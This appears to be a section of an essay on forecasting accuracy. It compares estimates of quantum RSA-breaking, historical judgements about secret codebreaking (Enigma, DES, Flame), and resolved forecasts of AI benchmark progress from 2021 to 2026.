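In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly. Forecasts of when someone will use one to factor RSA-2048 remain unresolved. They depend partly on how many physical *qubits*, the quantum counterpart of bits, the attack requires, and estimates of that number have changed sharply. Most of these qubits correct errors in the others.

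In 2019 the estimate was that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 20 million physical qubits. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that Craig Gidney of Google reduced this in 2025 to under one million, running for less than a week. In February 2026 the Australian company Iceberg Quantum claimed that fewer than 100,000 would be enough. Aaronson called the claim "entirely plausible" in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, but he had not checked the details. Later in 2026 researchers led by the French company Alice & Bob estimated that it would take 22,593 qubits running for 3.14 days.

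Chip's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) cautions that these figures describe different designs under different assumptions, so the fall from 20 million does not measure progress in any one machine. A fairer comparison is with Alice & Bob's own 2023 estimate of 350,000, which gives a fifteenfold fall in about three years. The company has an interest in showing its approach works, and no independent experts had yet reviewed the paper.

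The latest estimate also depends on hardware that doesn't exist. The design assumes each qubit will go 100 years without a certain kind of error, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. The company has so far achieved an average of 44 minutes. If qubits lasted one hour, nearly a million times less than assumed, the attack would need about 45,000 of them, only twice as many as in the design. Falling short on other requirements, such as controlling and cooling tens of thousands of qubits at once, may matter more.

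Forecasting the date requires estimating both the number of qubits needed and the number that engineers will have built. IBM aims to build a machine with 100,000 qubits by 2033. That machine would be 200 times too small by the 2019 estimate and could be up to ten times too small by Gidney's. It would be large enough by Iceberg's estimate if it suited the design and met its error rates. A forecaster who trusted IBM's plan would have had to bring the date forward twice in a year, without anyone building a better computer. Rivest's estimate failed in the same way, because he held the factoring method constant and varied only the machine.

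Quantum computers have hardly any factoring trend to extend. The curves for RSA began with computers that could already factor 71-digit numbers, but Cook remarks in *New RSA number factored* that quantum computers still can't factor 21 without cheating.

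## Judging opponents with secret knowledge: Enigma, DES and Flame

Researchers who factor a large number usually publish the result, so forecasters can check their estimates against it. Intelligence agencies hide what they can do, so an outsider judging whether an opponent is already reading a cipher, or has built a secret weakness into one, may wait decades for the answer. Once the secret comes out, we can score the judgement like any other forecast.

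### A cipher with 10^20 settings

In the Second World War, German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, a machine that looked like a typewriter. Each key press sent a current through a set of rotors, which turned as the operator typed, and through a plugboard, which swapped letters in pairs. The army's rotors could be arranged and positioned in about a million ways, and the plugboard could be wired in about 150 trillion ways, which made more than 10^20 combinations.

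A. Ray Miller, writing for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, traces German confidence in Enigma to the machine's huge number of possible combinations. The historian Rebecca Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, blames the Germans for neglecting the practical mathematics of cipher machines. An attacker would need to search all 10^20 combinations only if no method were better than trying them one by one.

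The British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on earlier Polish work, guessed that a message contained a certain phrase, called a *crib*. A machine called a *bombe* then ran through the rotor positions and rejected any that were inconsistent with the crib under every plugboard setting. For an army message, the bombe had about a million positions to test, and the plugboard's enormous number of settings added little to the work.

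German experts knew of this weakness. The Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946) reports that Otto Buggisch, an army cryptanalyst, told his interrogators that one of Enigma's faults was that an enemy could set up all of the roughly one million rotor alphabets without the plugboard and perhaps work from there to a solution. The Germans relied on the number of possible settings as if an attacker had to try them all, but a shortcut like this one could reduce the work.

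According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, Bletchley Park had broken into more than 200 networks of Enigma keys by 1945, many of them only irregularly. In mid-November 1944 it was breaking 77% of air force traffic and 18% of army traffic.

### The inquiry of October 1941

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, noticed in September 1941 that Allied convoys were starting to avoid his patrol lines. The British had seized an Enigma machine from the submarine U-110 in May and taken cipher documents from weather ships. By September they were reading submarine messages with a delay of about 41 hours, which fell to 26 by October. On 28 September Dönitz learned that a British submarine had surprised two of his boats at a remote refuelling point. He told the naval staff that either someone had compromised the ciphers or there was a traitor.

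The staff finished their inquiry on 24 October. The Naval Submarine League has published a digest of a 1985 article by the historian Timothy Mulligan, which describes the four cases they examined:

| Suspicious event | Explanation the staff accepted |
|---|---|
| A British message placed U-boats in the South Atlantic while they were still on their way | The boats had used their radios west of Spain, and one had sunk a tanker |
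| A British submarine appeared at the refuelling point | A real trap would have involved more than one submarine, so it was probably checking likely supply points |
| The British captured a supply ship and the submarine U-570 | The crews had had time to destroy the most important code books |
| A British shipping order seemed to reflect the U-boats' patrol pattern | The British had sightings, air reconnaissance and excellent radio direction finding |

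The British had read a radio message in which U-111 named the refuelling place, and they had sent their submarine there. But the staff concluded that the cipher was safe.

Each explanation was plausible, but four coincidences together should have worried the staff more than any one of them. Suppose the staff had started with a 5% probability that the British were reading Enigma, and that each event was three times as likely if the British were reading it as if they were not. Four independent events would multiply the odds by 81 and raise the probability to 81%. This calculation somewhat overstates the case, because the investigators had picked out the most suspicious events from many.

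The innocent explanations were also weak evidence that Enigma was secure. According to Ratcliff, Allied commanders could act on a decrypted message only if a second source, such as direction finding or a prisoner's interrogation, could serve as a cover story. The Germans could therefore expect to find an innocent explanation whether or not the British were reading Enigma. They could have tested Enigma better by announcing a false meeting place only in Enigma messages and seeing whether Allied forces came.

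### Why later warnings changed so little

The German navy reviewed its ciphers again in February 1943 and judged them secure. On 10 August it received a much more direct warning, which *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (2014) reproduces. A Swiss-American source in the US Navy Department reported that the Allies had been deciphering orders to U-boats for several months. At about the same time, the Germans found that Allied forces had visited all their submarine rendezvous in early August.

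The navy's security experts replied that the enemy could not be reading its messages continuously. They conceded that the enemy might have recovered cipher documents from a sunken U-boat, so they ordered operators to use the keyword "Andromeda". Operators opened a sealed envelope containing a secret word and used its letters to shift the printed settings. An enemy who had captured those settings then had only eight rotor orders and 26 plugboard variants to try. The procedure gave even less protection against codebreakers who could find new settings by machine.

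Other evidence had reached people who didn't share it. *Der Fall WICHER*, an NSA study by Meyer, reports that German army cryptanalysts found decrypted Enigma messages among captured Polish papers in 1939. The senior Polish officers they questioned confirmed the success but couldn't explain the method. German experts found a flaw in how operators transmitted each message's starting position, but they doubted that the Poles could have carried out the huge calculation needed to exploit it. They corrected the procedure in 1940 and stopped worrying.

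Meyer thinks that the navy never learned about the Polish decrypts and that the armed forces' cipher bureau never saw the 1943 warning from Washington. A prisoner in North Africa had also mentioned a very large Anglo-American "park" of punch-card machines, but nobody followed up the remark. Meyer suspects the prisoner meant Bletchley Park.

By 1944 the experts were still wrong only about how much effort the Allies would make. A naval report of July 1944 accepted that someone could solve the naval Enigma with "extraordinary mechanical outlay", but concluded that the question didn't justify building such a machine. Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein then studied the problem for a few months and showed that an enemy could break the three-rotor machine with a crib of 25 letters, 70,000 punched cards and about 220 hours of sorting, or roughly a day on ten sorting machines. Meyer says the crib was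 50 letters, but the attack was practical with either length.

The Army Security Agency also found that German security studies had never used real traffic. The experts therefore didn't see how many cribs their operators supplied, for instance by sending the same message in several keys.

Meyer disputes the usual view that the Germans suspected nothing. He notes that from 1943 they tightened almost every procedure, spread messages over more keys and kept important orders off Enigma. These measures are signs of real suspicion, but they were meant mainly to guard against traitors and captured documents. Some German officers moved their most secret messages to a teleprinter cipher they trusted completely, but the Allies were reading that too. In February 1943 the manufacturer was ready to produce a new kind of rotor that would probably have stopped the codebreakers, but officials delayed because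 they still considered Enigma secure.

After the Allied landings in North Africa in late 1942, an intelligence officer persuaded General Martini, the air force's chief signal officer, to lower his belief in Enigma's security from 100% to 80%. It isn't clear what Martini meant by 80%. If he meant the probability that the enemy could not read Enigma, his Brier score is 0.64, which is better than the 1 for his earlier certainty but worse than the 0.25 he would have scored with a forecast of 50%.

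The Allies had also been slow to recognise that their own ciphers had been broken. German codebreakers were reading the Allied convoy cipher, Naval Cipher No. 3. According to *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, the Allies proved this in May 1943 and replaced the cipher on 10 June. The proof came from decrypted German messages that contained information from the convoy cipher. The Germans couldn't break the high-grade ciphers that carried Enigma intelligence, so they had no similar way to discover that Enigma had been broken.

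### Two suspicions about DES

In 1977, the US National Bureau of Standards adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed with advice from the NSA. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round, eight substitution tables replace six-bit values with four-bit values, and most of the cipher's strength depends on those tables.

The tables had changed while the NSA was reviewing the design, and neither organisation would publish the rules for choosing them. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables so that it could read other people's messages.

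Later evidence pointed the other way. In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two cryptographers in Israel, published a new attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes in the key in a way that leaves the difference between the two messages unchanged, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key. The tables change the difference in ways the attacker can't predict with certainty, but some input differences lead to particular output differences unusually often. By counting how often each output difference appears, the attacker can work out bits of the key.

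The best pattern against DES survives two rounds about once in 234 tries. A chain of six survives about once in 234^6, or 2^47, tries, so the attacker needs about 140 trillion chosen messages, which makes the attack impractical. Many of the other tables Biham and Shamir tried made the cipher far easier to break.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks* (1994). The designers knew about the technique by 1974 and chose the tables to resist it. They kept their reasons secret after talking to the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked well on other ciphers.

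Coppersmith was defending his own team's work, but anyone can check the mathematics. Nobody can prove that the tables contain no other weakness, although cryptographers have looked for a deliberate one for nearly fifty years without finding one. The designers' lead also seems to have been limited. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that needs about 2^43 messages. The tables resist it less well, which suggests that the designers hadn't prepared for it.

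The critics had reasoned much as the German naval staff had, though they ended up suspicious rather than reassured. An agency would keep the design rules secret whether it had planted a weakness or used a secret method to remove one, so the secrecy was weak evidence for either.

They also complained that the key was too short. A 56-bit key has 2^56, or 7.2 × 10^16, possible values. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman (1977), in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*, estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try them all in about a day. The government disputed their figures. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

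| | Diffie and Hellman's design, 1977 | The machine built in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | Under $250,000 |
| Keys tested per second | 1 trillion | About 90 billion |
| Time to try every key | 20 hours | About 9 days |

The 1998 machine found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities, which was somewhat lucky. It tested about seven times as many keys per second for each dollar as the 1977 design. Computing had become cheaper by much more than that in 21 years, so the $20 million estimate was probably too low for 1977, though a single machine also costs more per chip than mass production would. But Diffie and Hellman were right about the main point, that someone with enough money could search every key without any new discovery.

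They could make this forecast from public knowledge because the key length was public and chip makers knew roughly what chips could do. Secret knowledge could only have made the attack cheaper, so if their engineering was sound, the attack would have cost the NSA no more than their figure. Judging the tables, however, required knowing about every possible attack, including those that only the designers had discovered. Public knowledge can therefore expose a weak cipher but can't establish that one is safe from an opponent who knows more.

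### Flame

Flame was spying software that security researchers found in May 2012, mainly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It had been in use for at least two years. Newspapers attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has confirmed this. Flame spread across local networks disguised as a Windows update, and the disguise required a digital signature that appeared to come from Microsoft.

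Flame's makers forged a Microsoft certificate using a chosen-prefix collision in MD5, an old hash function that part of Microsoft's system still accepted. They got the system to sign a harmless-looking certificate, then copied the signature onto a second certificate with the same MD5 hash.

Public researchers already knew such a forgery was possible. Marc Stevens and two colleagues had published a chosen-prefix attack on MD5 in 2007. In December 2008 a larger team, including Stevens, used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge the certificate of an authority that browsers trusted. They warned everyone to stop using MD5 for signatures.

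In *Counter-cryptanalysis* (2013), Stevens reported that Flame's forged certificate contained traces of a collision attack that didn't match any published one. Flame's makers must therefore have had skilled cryptographers who developed their own version of the attack. This doesn't show that they could do anything to MD5 that public researchers couldn't, because the public attack could produce the same kind of forgery. They may have been years ahead or not ahead at all, depending on when they developed their method, which we can't determine from the certificate alone.

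Someone relying on published research could have forecast that a well-funded attacker would be able to forge an MD5 signature by 2012. Foreseeing Flame itself was harder, because it required knowing that Microsoft still had an exploitable weakness and that someone had found it.

### Missing knowledge and missing feedback

A gap in knowledge can close much faster than a gap in skill. A weaker chess player can see the whole board and still miss the stronger player's move, and explaining one move doesn't help much with the next. But once Biham and Shamir had published their attack, other cryptographers could see why some tables were better than others, even if they could never have invented the attack themselves. Frowein's study suggests that the German navy also had enough skill to understand how its cipher could be broken, but did not seriously consider the question until late in the war.

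The two gaps can also occur together, since an agency that hires the best mathematicians may get both better methods and more secrets. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of its advantage comes from each. They may overrate the agency on problems where it has no secret method if they assume it is simply cleverer, but if they assume it knows only what they know, they repeat the mistake the Germans made with Enigma.

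Concealment also removes the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition. Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, still insisted in 1970 that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. Ratcliff reports that Bonatz had talked to former enemy specialists after the war and was certain they would have mentioned such a success. He took their silence as confirmation, but they were under orders to keep the secret. In 1974 the British government officially revealed it, 34 years after Bletchley Park first read the main German air force key.

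The known cases are a poor sample for estimating how far ahead secret agencies usually are. They leave out successful attacks that are still secret, and include only those that became public, for example because someone found the software, a participant published or a government opened its archives. Agencies also rarely announce what they tried and failed to break, so groundless fears of their abilities seldom get corrected. Dönitz's worry about his ciphers in April 1941, a few weeks before the British seized the Enigma machine from U-110, was apparently groundless. It is on record mainly because later events made historians search the files.

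## Forecasting the progress of AI systems since 2021

Unlike codebreaking agencies, AI companies usually want people to know what their systems can do. They report scores on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of problems for testing models, so anyone who predicts next year's best score can check the prediction within a year. Since 2021 researchers have collected many such forecasts, often with probabilities, and these provide a fairer test than the records from chess and cryptography. Because the forecasts cover models both below and above human level, we can check whether forecasts got worse once models overtook the forecasters, or only when progress was unusually fast.

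### A contest decided on its last day

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. He asked forecasters to predict the best scores models would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two most important were MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

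In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first results with the forecasts. The best model had solved 6.9% of the MATH problems in 2021. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress on a video-recognition benchmark was slightly faster than expected, and progress on recognising images altered to fool a model was slightly slower.

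The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model announced on the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters would still have badly misjudged when a model would score above 50%, which they didn't expect until 2025.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made some forecasts look too confident, but the limit doesn't explain the MATH error. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later estimated a 90% chance that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt had also paid a group called Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 score, with no restriction on its shape. The 2022 result was already at the 75th percentile of that forecast.

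Steinhardt thinks he and most other machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters. He had been surprised that they expected so much progress by 2025. A reader of his post suggested looking at how fast scores on earlier benchmarks had risen after publication. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same increase later seen on MATH.

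When the forecasters made their forecasts, the best model failed 93% of the problems, so being outperformed by the model can't be why they missed this jump.

A year later, models scored better on MATH than most people would, and the forecasts had improved. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored predictions for June 2023, including his own. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th percentile of his forecast for that benchmark. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did. Hypermind forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%.

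The forecasts may have improved because the forecasters had a year of feedback, or because progress on MATH had slowed from 43 points a year to 19. Steinhardt had written down his reasons in advance, and found that he had named most of the sources of progress. He had overlooked that larger models would also train on more data and that the next record-holder might train on less mathematics than Minerva, but these omissions partly offset each other.

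Some outsiders were forecasting a number that other people already knew. One participant declined to answer a question about MMLU because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it.

### Four surprises from one source

The largest set of resolved forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It brought together 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened in AI:

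| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were closely related, since the same few companies built the models and the same improvements raised several scores at once. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, so seeing all four would be overwhelming evidence of miscalibration.

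Suppose a weather forecaster gives each of four neighbouring towns a 10% chance of rain every day, and it always rains in all four or none. If it rains in all four on one day in ten, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Likewise, if a single underlying speed of AI progress determined all four outcomes in the tournament, the chance of seeing them together could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four forecast probabilities, or 8.6% using the experts' forecasts.

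The true figure for the superforecasters is probably between one in 32,000 and one in 43. Even one in 43 is a good reason to suspect that they expected too little progress. But it is much weaker evidence than four separate failures would be, and it can't show how well calibrated they would be over other periods.

The experts forecast better on these four questions, with an average logarithmic score of 2.2 bits against 3.7 for the superforecasters. Some of this advantage may have come from hearing about Google's Minerva sooner. The superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at only 55% in the tournament's first stage, around the time Google announced Minerva. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have known about it when they answered.

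Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where it made them less accurate. The table gives the median forecasts for 2024:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

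People can badly misjudge a technology that does not outperform them. The forecasters also made predictions about hydrogen costs and carbon capture. The superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the experts expected 60 times as much. Specialists may be more optimistic about their own field, which would make their forecasts more accurate when it progresses quickly but less accurate when it stalls.

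Across all resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there is only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

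These simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the overall result doesn't justify forecasting "no change" for AI benchmarks. It suggests that forecasters should start from a trend and depart from it only for a good reason.

Accuracy on these questions also gave the institute almost no evidence about who would be right in the long run, because the more accurate participants were about as worried about human extinction as the others.

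### Passing the experts on schedule

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, mostly its newsletter readers and followers on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals with high expectations of AI, half of whom thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

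The last column below is the actual gain divided by the gain the median respondent expected. A figure above 1 means progress was faster than forecast. The starting scores include the result for OpenAI's o3 model where Epoch AI gives one.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
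| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |

RE-Bench is the clearest test here of how accurate forecasts are when models overtake people, because a score of 1 represents the level of human experts. The forecasters correctly expected models to pass the experts and end the year slightly ahead. The result is approximate because it covers only five of the seven tasks and some of the strongest models weren't tested, but there is no sign that the forecast became less accurate at the human level. By the same measure, progress on MATH in the first year of Steinhardt's contest was 7.5 times what forecasters expected, though the best model had begun that year far below human level.

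The Cybench error had more ordinary causes. Some respondents ignored the existing trend and reasoned that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks.

The forecasters may have predicted a higher score on SWE-bench Verified than its faulty problems allowed. Epoch AI doubted that such problems had held scores down to 80%, and put the error rate at 5–10%. But in February 2026, OpenAI said it had audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those, or 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore still have scored below 88%.

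The respondents did worse on the effects of AI outside benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a months-old baseline of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. The respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

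They also gave median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy, and the outcomes depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as its models' abilities.

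### Forecasts of things that had already happened

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys 339 experts along with superforecasters and members of the public. Most of its questions are still open, but the experts' forecast on one soon proved too low. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

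The error looks larger than it was because the set contained only 15 problems. A reader of the report pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it raised the collective total by only two. If we treat the problems as a random sample, the 95% range for its true success rate is 15% to 58%. The expert forecast for 2026 is just below that range.

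The best models had started at about 7%, as with MATH in 2021. At that level a trend is hard to see, and one improvement that makes a whole class of problems solvable can multiply the score. This is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that extrapolation works best on tasks where AI already has some competence. Forecasters therefore made their largest benchmark errors about models that were much weaker than human experts.

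Experts underestimated AI progress in biology by more. For *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published on 1 July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and superforecasters when AI would match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most experts said 2030 or later, but the institute found that a model had already reached that level in early 2025.

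The experts made this kind of error because they didn't know what existing models could do, not because they failed to foresee progress. Nobody had yet run the relevant test, which could have corrected their forecast in an afternoon.

The panel has also forecast METR's measure of task length. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a success rate of 80% instead of the usual 50%. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model's task length was 1.5 hours.

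| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median date for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question stays open until the end of the year, so the experts' forecast can turn out to be at most 18 minutes too high, but it could be too low by any amount.

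The experts' forecast for December almost exactly matches a doubling every seven months. At that pace, models would reach eight hours in about September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Experts seem to have expected the trend to continue for eight months and then slow sharply. Superforecasters expected a milder slowdown. The eight-hour date will be a better test of their judgement than the year-end figure, which was close to the trend.

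### Dates that move by decades

Forecasts of more distant achievements can't be scored yet, but repeated surveys show how unstable they are. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers, most of them in 2019, who gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had put the date at 2059.

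In the same survey, the forecast date for machines that could do almost all human work barely changed, from 2058 to 2060. Forty-nine people who had also answered in 2016 moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076 after three years of rapid progress, though with so few people this may be chance. In a more recent survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the date moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047.

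LEAP's median expert now gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AI can outperform leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Respondents must therefore forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected that it had presented predictions on an earlier, similarly designed question as ordinary probabilities.

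### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates. In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's first year and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace described. If that pace continued, events the scenario places two years after its start would take about three years.

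The forecasters were grading their own work, and a scenario describes one possible path, which may be faster than its authors' median forecast. They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter. Their main forecast is of when an AI will be so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI.

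Prominent people in the industry have made larger errors. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists 11 well-known predictions. Of the five it considers settled, only the prediction of a mathematical olympiad gold medal by 2025 came true. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its list is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

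METR provided a much better test in 2025, when it studied whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Specialists in economics and machine learning predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%, and the developers expected it to save about a quarter. The developers actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI than when they weren't.

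After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time. Their extensive experience with the tools had given them no useful feedback, because they had never seen how long the same task would have taken without AI. METR later repeated the study with newer tools and saw signs of a speed-up, but considered the results unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to submit tasks they might have to do without AI.

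The experts in this trial made the opposite error to those who forecast benchmark scores, although both groups judged AI models from the same period. Benchmarks consist of well-defined problems with automatically marked answers. The developers in the trial had to explain large projects to the model and check and correct its work, and a high benchmark score doesn't measure how long that takes.

Ten forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, show a similar difference between tasks. In January 2026 she chose five things she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave a 20% chance. If she is calibrated, about five of the ten should happen. She reviewed the forecasts on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

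By then, AI had clearly done two of the tasks, finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. It had probably written a simple game. It had also found proofs good enough for a top mathematics journal, though perhaps it had not written the papers to explain them. It seemed likely to make a coherent four-minute film by December. But nobody had shown an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and organising a wedding was far beyond its abilities.

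Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead, yet the number reached was in line with her probabilities. She also notes that clearly described tasks are easier to forecast and easier for AI, so they make overall progress look better than it is. Her separate forecast of METR's task length, made in the same month, already looked too low by early March.

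### When would AI match the forecasters?

Superforecasters have now had to consider when AI systems will forecast as well as they do. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI models with people by asking both to predict future events. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that, in the first version of the benchmark, the best models did only about as well as the median forecast of ordinary people.

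In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* described a recent podcast disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, expected it to take 10–15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extended the line on ForecastBench's graph expected AI to match them in 2026 or 2027.

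Cowen's forecast and the trend were much closer to what happened. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. In September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

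In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks this was probably true then but that AI is now close to human performance.

He would have found little reason to expect this in Metaculus's regular contests between professional forecasters and teams of AI programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' scores, where zero means a tie and a negative number means that the people won:

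| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A straight line through the first four scores would have predicted about −30 by spring 2026, which was wrong even about the direction of change, although the ForecastBench trend gave nearly the right date. Each season used new questions and different bots, so the scores don't measure a steady quantity the way chess ratings do. The samples are also small. *FutureEval spring results* (2026) describes a comparison on just 99 questions, so few that luck could hide a real difference in skill.

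The summer result is effectively a tie, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The result also depended on choosing the best bots, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

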